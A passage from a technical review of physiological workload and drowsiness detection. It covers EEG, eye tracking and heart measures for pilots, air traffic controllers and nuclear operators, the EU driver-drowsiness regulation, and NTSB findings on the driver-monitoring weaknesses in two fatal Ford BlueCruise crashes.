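The expert ratings make the labels more credible as measures of demand, but the labels are still confounded with the manoeuvre. An aircraft taxis on low power, while a steep turn presses the pilot into the seat. Because the data from all the pilots were pooled, a classifier tested on one student's steep turn had probably been trained on other students' steep turns, so it could have learned the physical signs of each manoeuvre.

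The selected features support both interpretations. Six of the 15 features in the more accurate version were ratios of frontal theta to alpha at the back of the head, a standard workload index. Taheri Gorji and colleagues cite an earlier flight study of fifteen pilots by Wilson and Hankins, in which theta also rose and alpha fell with mental demand. But another six came from electrodes at the sides of the head, which readily pick up activity from the jaw muscles. Testing the classifier on easy and hard versions of one manoeuvre would show whether it still worked when the movements were the same.

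| Analysis | Aircraft | Pilots analysed (recorded) | Labels | Test | Accuracy (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehais and colleagues | DR400 | 18 (22) | Monitoring or flying | Fitted afterwards, five-fold on the same flights | 70.8% (50%) |
| Haseeb and colleagues | DR400, same flights | 17 (22) | Monitoring or flying | Fitted afterwards, nine-fold on the same flights | 84.6% (50%) |
| Gateau and colleagues | DR400 | 12 (14) | Easy or hard instructions | Trained on the first ten instructions, run live on the next ten | 78.3% (50%) |
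| Taheri Gorji and colleagues | Piper Archer or Cessna 172 | 10 (not stated) | Manoeuvre | Fitted afterwards, ten-fold on pooled flights | 91.7% or 68.3% (33%) |

Only Gateau and colleagues tested a detector that they had trained beforehand, and they had trained it only minutes earlier. None of the four analyses tested a classifier on a later flight by the same pilot. The losses between sessions that the Air Force and competition studies found would therefore add to any difficulty caused by flight.

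### What flight adds to the signal

Engine vibration shakes the electrodes and their contacts, and radios and GPS antennas add electrical interference. Pilots add muscle signals when they talk on the radio or turn their heads to look for traffic. Independent component analysis can separate out some of these sources when there are many electrodes, but Dehais and colleagues point out that a six-electrode headset has too few. Developers therefore have to trade comfort against the ability to clean the signal. Taheri Gorji and colleagues had enough electrodes, but part of their cleaning relied on someone inspecting the recordings by eye, which is not possible in a live detector.

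fNIRS is less sensitive to electrical interference and blinks, but sunlight contains the same near-infrared wavelengths that it measures. Gateau and colleagues covered the headband with aluminium foil, a dark ski band and a cap, and still lost one pilot's recording because too much light reached the sensors.

Sunlight changes pupil size and can also overwhelm the infrared light that many eye trackers shine on the eye. In *Correlation Between Physiological and Performance-Based Metrics to Estimate Pilots' Cognitive Workload*, Hebbar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021) looked for pupil measures that would work in changing light. They gave 21 people a spoken n-back task while lamps switched on and off at random. Measures of how much the pupil fluctuated, rather than how large it was, were still higher in the 3-back than in the 1-back. But the room never got brighter than 150 lux, and outdoor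 daylight often exceeds 10,000 lux, so the result does not show that these measures would work in a sunlit cockpit.

Acceleration can shift both the sensors and the pilot's blood. In a level turn at 45 degrees of bank, the usual minimum for a steep turn, the pilot's weight rises to about 1.4 times normal (1/cos 45°). Gateau and colleagues warn that the effects of acceleration and headband movement on fNIRS are unresolved, and their own pilots flew straight and level. A fighter pilot can experience several times normal weight, which drains blood from the head and could be mistaken for a change in brain activity.

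Heat is a particular problem for skin sensors. The four pilots in Chowdhury and colleagues' study had average wrist temperatures 2.0 to 4.8 °C higher in flight than beforehand. Skin conductance rose steadily in the three pilots with usable recordings, which may reflect arousal, a warm cabin or both. In two of them, it peaked after the flight, while they were pushing the aircraft back to its parking place. A detector could in principle have discounted that peak because an accelerometer recorded the effort, but accelerometers do not measure cockpit temperature. Taheri Gorji and colleagues note that sweat also affects EEG electrodes.

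Published accuracy usually leaves out the pilots whose recordings failed. Dehais and colleagues lost data from four of 22 pilots because of synchronisation faults. If a detector had to guess for those four, average accuracy would fall from 70.8% to about 67%. This estimate may be too low, because the faults affected matching the EEG to other data, which not every live detector would need to do. Losing a sensor signal, however, would directly affect a working system. One of Chowdhury and colleagues' four skin-conductance recordings went flat partway through the session, possibly because the sensor lost contact with the skin. A detector must treat such a signal as missing, not as a sign of calm.

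### Helicopters, jets and long flights

Evidence from larger or faster aircraft is much more limited. *Electro-Encephalography and Electro-Oculography in Aeronautics* describes a study by Di Stasi and colleagues of military helicopter pilots, whose EEG power was higher during take-off and landing than during less demanding procedures. Workload changed with the phase of flight, so other differences between phases could explain the result, and muscle tension could also have raised the measured power.

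Recent work has added few measurements from real flights. *Cognitive Engagement Profiling of Pilots in High-Speed, High-Threat Scenarios* (D'Alessandro, Mackie and colleagues, 2025) used the engagement index to study eight US Army test pilots on 24 helicopter flights in a NASA motion simulator, at 120 to 240 knots. Responses varied greatly between individuals, even in this experienced group.

The full title of *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) names the SR20 aircraft, but the study's 37 cadets flew it on a desktop simulator. The researchers say that most EEG research on pilot workload still uses simulators. Their design has the same weakness as the DR400 circuits, because every cadet turned left before turning right. The cadets rated the right turn as more demanding, but the EEG differences between the turns could partly reflect their order.

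The same review describes a study in which Sauvet and colleagues used a single EEG channel to detect low vigilance in airline crews on real long-haul flights. Low vigilance is a different target from overload, and it suits long flights because crews may have little to do for hours. A single channel is also easier to wear than a full cap. The workload classifiers come from flights of little more than an hour, and Dehais and colleagues think dry electrodes must become more comfortable before pilots can wear them for long periods. A headset that works on a short flight may also dry out, slip or come off during a long one.

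## Measurements in control rooms

Recording is easier in a control room than in a cockpit, because operators usually sit indoors, in steady light and without engine vibration. Even so, researchers have mostly studied control-room staff in simulators. In *Assessment of operators' mental workload using physiological and subjective measures*, Fallahi, Motamedzade and colleagues (2016) wrote that most attempts to tell workload levels apart had taken place in laboratories. In *Predicting Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning*, Lemetti, Meyer and colleagues write that the use of eye tracking to estimate controllers' workload is largely unexplored in realistic operational settings.

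### Recordings during real shifts

Fallahi and colleagues recorded 40 men at work as they monitored a power plant (16), city traffic (16) or a cement works (8). The team asked operators and supervisors when the work was light and when it was heavy, then chose one light and one heavy period for each participant, on different days. They recorded heart signals and a single EEG channel for five minutes in each period, as well as at rest and at the end of a shift.

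| Measure | Rest | Low workload | High workload | End of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 75.9 | 77.8 | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| Theta (microvolts) | 13.1 | 14.1 | 15.5 | 10.4 |
| Alpha (microvolts) | 10.8 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 10.3 |
| NASA-TLX rating | – | 52.1 | 63.4 | – |

Between low and high workload, heart rate, theta and alpha all changed in the direction that laboratory studies predict, but only slightly. Heart rate rose by 1.9 beats per minute, while the standard deviation between operators was about 6. By the formula in the section on controlled experiments, a single five-minute reading from an operator with an unknown baseline would separate the two levels with about 56% accuracy for heart rate, 54% for theta and 59% for alpha. Heart rate was highest at the end of the shift, when the men were sitting in a quiet room, so a detector with a fixed threshold could have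 classified rest as overload.

The significance tests are hard to trust because their degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of people and groups, correspond to 57 people in four groups, while the paper describes 40 people in three groups.

The conditions were also easier than in ordinary work. The team asked operators to move as little as possible and not to talk to colleagues during the recordings, and no accident or sudden change in workload occurred. The study shows that EEG and heart recordings are possible during a shift, but not that they would remain usable while a crew deals with a fault.

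### Air traffic controllers in simulators

Germany's Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (BAuA) developed an EEG workload index in the laboratory and then tested it on 21 air traffic controllers. In *Indexing Mental Workload During Simulated Air Traffic Control Tasks*, Radüntz, Fürstenau and colleagues (2020) describe the aim as validation under realistic settings, but the controllers managed simulated arrivals. The scenarios differed in the number of aircraft and in whether a flight requested priority. Controllers also rated their own workload.

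The team did not retrain its classifiers for the new people or the new task, so this is a harder test than most described so far. But the results are correlations and group differences, not error rates. Scores from scenarios with similar traffic correlated at 0.67 to 0.81, which the team takes as evidence of stability. Such a high correlation can also come from lasting differences between people. If three controllers scored 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 in every scenario, the correlation would be perfect even though the index did not respond to traffic.

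Splitting the controllers by their workload ratings gives better evidence. The index differed significantly between traffic levels, and between scenarios with and without the priority request, only among controllers who reported that their workload varied. This pattern would be expected if the index follows experienced workload rather than the number of aircraft. However, each subgroup contained only some of the 21 controllers, so the lack of significant differences among those who reported no variation could reflect low statistical power.

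Lemetti and colleagues used eye tracking, which needs no contact with the skin. They studied eighteen licensed Swedish controllers, who had almost 20 years' experience on average and worked on a radar simulator with operational hardware and software. Each controller completed a light, a moderate and a heavy scenario of 35 to 45 minutes. Two infrared cameras below the main screen recorded blinks, pupil size, gaze and head movements. Every three minutes, the controllers rated their workload aloud on a ten-point scale.

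The team had planned to count ratings of 7 to 9 as "high" workload, because on this scale they mean that the controller can manage only with reduced awareness of the situation. Hardly anyone gave a rating above 4, so the team counted 4 or more as high, although a 4 means that the controller can still solve the situation by measures that reduce capacity. Even then, only about 48 of the 667 three-minute intervals were high, nearly all of them in the heavy scenario. The team thinks controllers may under-report workload to appear competent, in which case some intervals labeled "low" were demanding.

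The best classifier used all 42 eye and head measures and had an average sensitivity of 82% across the two classes. Its average precision, the share of intervals assigned to a class that belonged to it, was 90%. Because high workload was rare, these averages imply that the classifier detected about two-thirds of the high-workload intervals and that about five in six of its high-workload labels were correct. Removing the least useful measures raised the summary score from 0.849 to 0.870, but the team ranked the measures using the whole dataset and tested the reduced set on the same data, so part of that gain may come from data leakage.

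These results do not show how the classifier would perform on an unseen controller. The team pooled the intervals from all 18 people and shuffled them before splitting, so most test intervals had neighbouring intervals from the same person and scenario in the training data. The best-performing method, k-nearest neighbours, gives each interval the label of the most similar training intervals. If a particular controller rated most of the heavy scenario 4 or above, the method could score well by matching that person's pupil and posture measurements.

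Lemetti and colleagues also describe an EEG study by Sciaraffa and colleagues, in which 35 controllers worked through 45-minute scenarios with one 15-minute segment at each of three workload levels. Accuracy reached 84%, where chance was 33%. But because each level had only one segment, a classifier can score well by recognising the segment rather than the workload. Controllers in the MINIMA and CODA trials, described earlier, also worked in simulators.

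### Reactor operators and simulated accidents

Nuclear operators train regularly in full-scale replicas of their control rooms, where researchers can record them during simulated accidents that almost never happen in real plants. *Cardiac measures of nuclear power plant operator stress* (2018) reports heart recordings from 20 operators during such training. The operators rated their stress, rather than their workload, from 0 to 10.

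| Situation | Average stress rating | Rise in heart rate from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor malfunction | 3.4 | 12% |
| Fire | 4.2 | 23% |
| Leak of radioactive steam | 4.6 | 14% |

The fire raised heart rate by about 18 beats per minute from a baseline of 75 to 80, more than twice the rise in the A320 experiment. Operators rated the steam leak as the more stressful accident, but it raised heart rate much less. Across all the situations, heart rate correlated with stress at 0.61, which corresponds to 37% of the variation. The correlation for RMSSD, a measure of heart-rate variability, was only −0.26.

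The researchers conclude that movement does not explain the heart-rate results, because physical activity shared only 22% of its variation with heart rate. But that is still a correlation of about 0.47, and an operator who walks quickly to a panel during a fire is both moving and stressed, so the two effects are hard to separate. The results also cannot show whether heart rate was responding to mental demand, because stress alone can raise it, as it did in Bagheri's experiment.

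The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has compared several measures directly. Hughes, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 3*, re-analysed four of the NRC's simulator studies. The studies used EEG, heart recordings, measurements of blood flow and oxygenation in the brain, and questionnaires, but not eye tracking. Three used simplified digital simulators and the fourth used a full-scale control room. In all four, participants followed an emergency procedure for a complete loss of alternating-current power.

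Participants did three kinds of task: "checking", in which they inspected an instrument once; "detection", in which they kept watching an instrument for a change; and operating a control. They generally rated detection as the most demanding, in line with other research on vigilance. The table shows how each measure changed from checking to detection. Changes are in rating points for the NASA-TLX and in percentage points relative to a resting baseline for the other measures.

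| Measure | 81 students, desktop | 71 students, touchscreen | 18 former operators, touchscreen | 30 former operators, full-scale control room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | −2.4 | +0.9 | +0.9 | −3.3 |
| Theta power | −2.2 | −11.8 | −31.9 | −39.6 |
| Blood oxygenation, right forehead | +1.0 | +1.9 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| NASA-TLX | +3.9 | +3.9 | +17.7 | Not rated by task |

Heart rate was higher during detection in two studies and lower in the other two. Theta power was lower in all four, although laboratory research predicts that it rises with workload. A detector that relied on theta would therefore have ranked the tasks in the wrong order. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the EEG may have picked up physical activity, such as moving to reach the controls. Someone standing still to watch a gauge produces fewer muscle signals than someone moving between instruments.

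Blood oxygenation, measured by fNIRS, agreed best with the ratings, but its change in the full-scale control room was small and not statistically significant. The report's abstract nevertheless states that the NRC's reviewers can have reasonable confidence in each measure. The heart-rate results do not support this, since the report found no consistent trend in them.

In a later NRC experiment on automation, *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues had 45 students carry out a similar procedure on a simplified simulator with two kinds of automated help. One kind waited for approval at each step, and the other went ahead unless the student objected. Students rated their workload higher with the second kind, even though it did more of the work. Theta power was also higher, but heart rate and oxygenation did not differ. CODA's strongest mode also acts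 unless the controller vetoes it, so its designers cannot assume that switching it on will relieve an overloaded controller.

The EEG analysis covered only 32 of the 45 students. Some were left out because they had not completed both scenarios, and others because of faults in the sensors, connections or data files.

### Few emergencies and long quiet periods

Training a classifier requires labelled examples of overload, which are rare in normal operations. Suppose a control-room position has one ten-minute period of overload a month. Collecting 50 such periods would take more than four years, and they would come from several operators, with only a few from each.

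Even a simulator study may include too few high-workload intervals to measure a detector's sensitivity precisely. With 48 such intervals, if the observed sensitivity is 65%, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 79%. This range assumes that the intervals are independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. More participants would help, but Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022), in *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, say that getting access to trained operators is one of the main difficulties of nuclear research. The NRC programme partly replaced operators with students, after simplifying the panels and tasks for people without nuclear knowledge. This gives larger samples, but a classifier trained on students would still have to work on people with decades of experience.

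Simulated emergencies also differ from real ones because operators in training expect something to go wrong and know that nobody will be hurt. In a real accident they would probably be more frightened, which could make a detector less accurate, as stress did in Bagheri's experiment.

Quiet periods provide hours of recordings but few events that could serve as labels. If no alarm sounds for three hours, an operator who has stopped paying attention makes no visible mistake. Researchers can insert artificial signals and time the responses, but the added task may itself restore the operator's attention. They also cannot label all quiet work "low workload". In the NRC studies, watching for a change was the most demanding task, and the operators in working control rooms gave even their "low" periods an average rating of 52 out of 100.

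### Crews, speech and movement

One operator's overload does not necessarily endanger the plant or the traffic, because control-room staff share work and a colleague may already be helping. A crew can also be in trouble when its average workload looks acceptable. If three operators have workload scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is 0.43, below a threshold of 0.5, although one of them is close to the limit. Monitoring each operator separately avoids this problem but produces more false alarms. If specificity is 90% for each operator and errors are independent, at least one false alarm would occur in 27% of the periods in which all three are in a normal state.

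Crew members also do different things in the same emergency. In the full-scale NRC study, one operator had 30 procedure steps, five of which involved detection, while the other had 39, only one of which did. A single "high workload" label for the whole crew would hide this difference.

*Modeling the cardiac indices of stress and performance* (2019) relates operators' heart measures and physical activity to their crews' performance in simulated incidents and accidents. Together, these measures accounted for 64% of the variation in how well crews gathered information and 41% of the variation in how long they took to resolve the situation. More stress was associated with poorer information-gathering and slower resolution. The measures were only weakly related to crews' diagnosis, use of procedures and collaboration.

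The 64% is the strongest of several results, and it measures how well a model fitted these crews rather than how well it would predict the performance of new ones. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since operators who can't find the information they need are likely to become stressed. Even so, the study has the advantage of comparing the signals with performance instead of a workload rating. *Promoting Operational Readiness of Control Room Crews Through Biosignal Measurements* (2021) describes a follow-up project that recorded 54 operators as they moved freely around a simulator. The project also examines whether an operator's role changes the relationship between workload and performance, but its published results are preliminary.

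Experimenters often replace some of the crew with their own staff. In Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023), *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 2*, an experimenter played the senior operator, and in the automation experiment each student worked with two researchers who followed a script. This gives every participant a similar experience, but scripted colleagues cannot take over part of the work when they notice someone struggling, as a real crew would.

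Crews also have to talk. Nuclear operators repeat instructions back, and controllers speak to pilots and to one another. Hughes and colleagues list speech, breathing, muscle activity and body position among the influences that could have hidden small effects of workload on the heart. The study of working control rooms asked people to be silent during recordings, but that removes the problem only for that time.

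### Estimating workload from traffic and plant data

Air traffic systems already record every aircraft and its route, and power-plant computers can record alarms and control actions. Software can estimate demand from these data, which is cheaper than measuring operators' physiology and doesn't require them to wear sensors.

Lemetti and colleagues describe several attempts to estimate controllers' workload. In 1999, Chatterji and Sridhar used a neural network to relate traffic statistics to controllers' own workload ratings. A later model, COMETA, combines traffic events with a list of the tasks each event creates for the controller. Gianazza (2017) took workload labels from records of routine operations. Control centres merge neighbouring sectors of airspace when there is little to do and split them when there is too much, so Gianazza labelled merged sectors as low workload, unchanged ones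 as medium and split ones as high. The method predicted the correct label about 82% of the time. Years of such records exist for whole control centres, whereas the eye-tracking study had 18 people. But the labels reflect managers' decisions, which may depend on the traffic count or on how many staff are available. They also do not show how any individual controller was coping.

The eye-tracking study's own figures allow a rough comparison. Suppose a rule ignores the controller and flags every interval in the heavy scenario.

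| Method | High-workload intervals detected | Alarms that are correct | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag the whole heavy scenario | 98% | 20% | 84% |
| Eye and head measures, all 42 | About 65% | About 83% | 82% |

The crude rule matches the classifier on balanced accuracy and misses almost nothing, but it produces about 190 false alarms, compared with about six for the classifier. In principle, then, eye tracking adds important information by picking out the difficult minutes within a busy session. It is unknown whether it would do this for a controller outside the training data. The crude rule also has an advantage here that it would not have with real traffic, because experts designed the heavy scenario to be much harder than the others. A fair test would compare a model trained on traffic data with one trained on traffic and eye data, using controllers who were in neither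 model's training data.

In a nuclear plant with computerised procedures, the software already records the current step, so it can identify checking or detection tasks with certainty. A classifier that infers the type of task from EEG therefore has little practical value. To be useful, physiological measures would have to show which of two operators on the same step is struggling. The NRC's comparison of measures does not test this, because it compares averages between tasks.

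Physiological measurements are most useful when demand is low, because traffic data cannot show whether a controller is inattentive or sleepy. Traffic data can warn of overload before it occurs, since flight plans show which aircraft are coming, but the amount of traffic a controller can handle also depends on fatigue. Twelve aircraft may be routine for a rested controller and too many for one at the end of a night shift.

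### Whether staff would accept monitoring

Even an accurate detector is useless if operators refuse to wear it. Servais, Cressonnier and colleagues surveyed 174 French controllers, trainees and instructors in 2023 for *Air Traffic Controllers’ Acceptability of Physiological and Behavioural Data Processing*. SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, funded the work, partly through CODA. Respondents rated the acceptability of each proposal from 0 to 100.

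| Proposal | Median acceptability |
|---|---|
| Only the controller sees the data | 100 |
| Anonymous data help to improve tools | 65 |
| A superior, colleague or safety investigator sees the data | 0 |
| Smartwatch for heart rate | 65 |
| Remote infrared eye-tracking cameras | 60 |
| Chest belt for heart rate | 20 |
| Eye-tracking glasses | 5 |
| EEG headband, helmet or cap (average) | 6 |

EEG, the sensor with the most research behind it, was among the least acceptable. Respondents objected less to overload detection itself. Among working controllers, the median acceptability of monitoring overload was 70 for those who had never used such sensors at work and 80 for the 18 who had. The second group may have been more willing from the start, so the difference does not show that using the sensors made controllers more accepting.

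The strongest objections concerned what others might do with the data. Controllers need a medical certificate to work, and some feared that a heart recording could reveal a condition that would end their career. Others mentioned surveillance and a lack of trust from management. If their employer introduced physiological monitoring, 72% expected their well-being to worsen and one person expected it to improve. However, 78% would accept monitoring in a temporary study, so volunteers' willingness in trials is a poor predictor of acceptance in daily use.

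The survey covers people in one country who chose to respond, and working controllers' opinions tended towards the two extremes, which a median hides. But the objection to sharing data affects how an employer could use a detector. A private warning would satisfy most respondents, but a system that prompts a supervisor to split a sector would not. A system that changes the automation might not satisfy them either, because colleagues could see the change and infer the reason.

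## Monitors already in service: drowsiness and attention

Workload detectors are still mostly experimental, but new cars, vans, buses and lorries in the European Union must already have a monitor that warns a drowsy driver. Some cars also have a camera that tracks where the driver is looking. Cars with hands-free driving can use this camera to allow self-steering only while the driver appears attentive.

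### Eyelids, steering, gaze and brain waves

The best-known measure of drowsiness is PERCLOS, commonly defined as the percentage of time that the eyelids cover at least 80% of the pupil. It is usually calculated over a minute or more, so it responds well to gradual changes but poorly to a first lapse. Suppose a driver's ordinary blinks give a value of 3% and the alarm threshold is 12%. A three-second microsleep raises the one-minute value to only 8%, although at 110 km/h the car travels more than 90 metres in those three seconds. A monitor that uses PERCLOS therefore needs a separate alarm for a single long closure.

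Other monitors measure how fast the eyelids move, because sleepy people close and reopen their eyes more slowly. Eyelid speed can reveal drowsiness before the eyes stay shut for long, but measuring it requires a fast sensor. A blink may last a fifth of a second, so a camera that takes 30 images a second records only about six images of it.

Cars can also detect drowsiness without observing the driver's body. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* describes two signs: the driver makes fewer small steering corrections and more large, fast ones, and the car's position in its lane varies more. According to TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, Volvo's system, the first in a production car, used a forward-facing camera to track changes in lane position. Many later systems rely mainly on steering, often combined with journey time and time of day.

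Gaze monitors are used to detect distraction. A camera facing the driver estimates head position and eye direction, and software assigns each gaze to a zone such as the windscreen, the central display or the footwell.

EEG headbands and caps, which some employers use for drivers of heavy vehicles, monitor the brain for the stronger theta and alpha rhythms that come with sleepiness. They work in the dark and regardless of what the wearer's hands are doing, but only if the wearer keeps them on and the electrodes stay in contact with the skin. In the driving-simulator data described earlier, EEG models estimated eye closure in new drivers only slightly better than a constant guess.

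### Why drowsiness is easier to detect than workload

Drowsiness leads to sleep, which has clear physical signs. Researchers can recognise sleep in an EEG recording, see the eyelids close, or count how often someone fails to press a button when a light comes on. They can also produce drowsiness reliably by keeping volunteers awake at night, whereas most of the experiments described earlier failed to overload their participants.

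The signs of drowsiness are also large and similar from person to person. Almost everyone's eyelids droop before sleep, but heart-rate variability under mental load may fall in one person and rise in another. Drowsiness usually builds up over many minutes, so a monitor can average its measurements for longer than an overload detector can.

These advantages are greatest when the driver is already very sleepy. A driver in the early stages of drowsiness may blink and steer almost normally, and a driver squinting into low sun may appear to have drooping eyelids.

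### The minimum that European law accepts

The EU regulation has applied since July 2022 and covers vehicles that can exceed 70 km/h. Manufacturers test their own systems on at least ten drivers, in a simulator or on the road. About every five minutes, drivers rate themselves on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 ("fighting sleep"). The system must warn drivers at level 8, when they are sleepy and making some effort to stay awake, and may warn them at level 7, when they are sleepy but making no effort to stay awake.

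To pass, a system needs an average sensitivity above 40% in a simulator or 35% on an open road, so it can miss more than half of drowsy episodes. The manufacturer can instead show that sensitivity is above 20% in a simulator, or 17.5% on an open road, for about 95% of drivers. The European Commission justifies these levels on the grounds that the systems measure drowsiness indirectly, people vary, and the technology is in a state of "relative immaturity". These are minimum requirements, so particular cars may do much better.

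A test of the minimum size can't measure sensitivity precisely. Suppose ten drivers each become drowsy once in a simulator, and a system passes if it warns at least five of them. A system with a true sensitivity of 30% would pass about 15% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 60% would fail about 17% of the time. In a test on open roads, only four warnings would be needed, and the 30% system would pass 35% of the time.

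The counting rules can also raise the score. If a driver's ratings go from 7 to 8 and back to 7, a warning as the driver reaches level 8 counts as a correct detection, but a missing warning does not count as a miss. Suppose 20 drivers go from 7 to 8, after which ten stay at 8 and ten return to 7. A system that warns four drivers in each group has warned 8 of 20, or 40%. Under the regulation, only the six unwarned drivers who stayed at 8 count as misses, so the official sensitivity is 8 out of 14, or 57%. The rule has a reason, since a single rating of 8 may be unreliable, but it still counts that rating when the system gave a warning and ignores it when the system did not.

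The acceptance criteria set no limit on false alarms. The regulation requires manufacturers to "avoid or minimise" errors in general terms, but a device that sounded every five minutes would reach 100% sensitivity and meet the numerical test. Drivers would probably silence it, which the regulation allows them to do until they next start the car.

The criteria also do not require manufacturers to report how many drivers the system could not track. This matters for cameras, which can fail to track the eyes behind sunglasses or in strong light. If a monitor detects 80% of drowsy episodes when it can track the eyes, but cannot track them in a fifth of episodes, it detects only 64% of all episodes. A car must display a fault signal if it detects that something is blocking a sensor, but the regulation exempts temporary causes such as sun glare.

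The requirements do not cover all driving. The system may take up to five minutes to begin monitoring once the car exceeds 70 km/h, and manufacturers can exclude up to 30 minutes of learning time from their results. The system only has to work on multi-lane roads with visible lane markings, so it may not protect a tired driver on an unmarked country road.

Self-ratings are a questionable standard for testing such a system. Optalert's *How to Validate a Driver Drowsiness Detection System* argues that tests against the Karolinska scale measure the wrong thing. Optalert sells drowsiness monitors, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but sleepy people may misjudge their own state, and asking for a rating may wake them up a little. The regulation also accepts EEG, PERCLOS or video ratings by at least three sleep experts, if the manufacturer shows that they are equivalent to the scale.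 PERCLOS is based on eyelid closure, so testing an eyelid monitor against it would partly compare the monitor with itself. None of these options requires evidence that warnings come before the errors they are supposed to prevent, such as missing signals or leaving the lane.

After the manufacturer's tests, an independent technical service checks the documents and runs a test the manufacturer proposed. One warning is enough to pass, and the service may repeat a failed run twice. The test can confirm that the warning works, but it gives almost no information about how often the system would detect a sleepy driver.

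### A wristband in a car that steers itself

A monitor that relies on steering stops working when the car steers itself. One alternative is to measure the driver's body. *Human-Centered Non-Intrusive Driver State Modeling Using Personalized Physiological Signals* (Puertas-Ramirez, Fernandez-Matellan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this approach on public motorways in Spain. Four men supervised a Toyota Prius with partial automation while wearing a wristband that recorded pulse, skin conductance, skin temperature and movement. A co-pilot took them through 16 scenarios that varied where they looked, whether they held the wheel and whether they were paying attention.

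The software sorted 30-second windows into four levels of awareness. Models trained on one driver averaged 92.7% accuracy, while models trained on several drivers reached 54%. For the driver with the most data, always guessing the most common level would be 36% accurate.

The gap between 92.7% and 54% probably overstates the benefit of a personal model. Neighbouring windows shared 27 of their 30 seconds, and the team split them at random into training and test sets, so almost every test window had a near-copy in the training set. The wristband also recorded hand movements, which changed with the scenario, so the classifier may have recognised what the driver was doing rather than how aware he was. A second drive by the same four men would have been a much better test. The study also induced inattention in experienced operators, so its results are weak evidence about ordinary drivers who become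 sleepy.

### Hands-free driving as a gate

Ford's BlueCruise controls steering and speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when the automation fails. On mapped motorways, drivers can take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph. The system starts only after a camera on the steering column detects that the driver is looking at the road, and the camera continues to monitor the driver's gaze afterwards.

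If the driver looks away for five seconds straight, the car displays a message and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument display, the message appears first and the chime follows three seconds later. If the driver still does not look up, the warnings become more urgent and the car eventually brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop. This system resembles the gates developers have proposed for workload detectors, but it measures gaze instead of mental state.

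*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines two crashes from early 2024 that exposed weaknesses in this gate. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away. The crashes killed three people in other vehicles.

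One weakness was that the five-second timer restarted whenever the camera detected a glance at the road of at least 0.2 seconds. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without a warning, spending 96% of the time looking elsewhere. At 75 mph, the car travels about 160 metres during each 4.8-second glance away.

The camera also could not detect drowsiness, because Ford had designed it only to detect distraction. A separate drowsiness monitor used steering data, but it worked only while the driver was steering by hand. The Mach-E therefore had no drowsiness monitor in hands-free mode, when drivers have least to do.

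### San Antonio: an attentive rating for a distracted driver

On a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, a Mach-E hit a stationary Honda at night. In the last five seconds, its driver looked at the central display for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, glancing briefly at the road in between. The glances at the road totalled one second according to the NTSB's analysis, but at most 0.4 seconds according to the factual part of its report. The driver-monitoring software rated the driver attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning. The camera's only saved photograph, taken two seconds before impact, showed one eye apparently closed and the other partly open.

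The driver had received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after looking away for at least five seconds. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but the first long glance began before that period, so the total should be measured over roughly the last 35. Hands-free driving remained available throughout because the system responded to each long glance separately, regardless of earlier ones.

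Euro NCAP, which rates car safety for European consumers, has stricter rules for its top ratings. The table compares these rules with the Ford system, using the NTSB's account of both.

| Feature | Ford system in the crashes | Euro NCAP requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Warning after one long look away | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short glances away | Not added up | Detected at 10 seconds within a 30-second period |
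| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated glances |
| Phone held at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) lists the minimum reset time among the quantities testers use. With a longer reset time, the pattern of brief glances would not have hidden the San Antonio driver's distraction, but the warning might still have come too late. If he looked at the road for two seconds between the two earlier warnings, the ten-second count would have restarted. The recorded glances would then have added up to ten seconds no earlier than about two and a half seconds before impact, when the car was less than 90 metres from the Honda. The three-second limit could have helped more, by interrupting his earlier long glances sooner.

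### Philadelphia: eyes forward, attention elsewhere

A week later, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. Its camera system recorded the driver's gaze as on the road for the full five seconds before the crash and rated her attentive with high confidence. But the saved photograph showed her holding a dark rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel, and the NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone. She was also impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. She was driving 27 mph over the limit in a work zone.

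Investigators put another driver in the same position in another Mach-E. When he looked at a phone held above the steering wheel, upright or sideways, the system consistently classified him as looking at the windscreen. The camera, mounted on the steering column, could not see anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The system correctly classified glances just below the windscreen as off the road, so poor eye tracking alone does not explain the error.

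A better camera position could solve the phone problem, but it would not show whether a driver is paying attention. People can look straight at a road while thinking about something else, and drunk drivers can keep their eyes forward while reacting slowly. Conversely, a driver who checks a mirror before changing lanes is looking away from the road ahead but paying attention to traffic. Looking at a screen for several seconds is good evidence of inattention, but looking ahead is much weaker evidence of attention.

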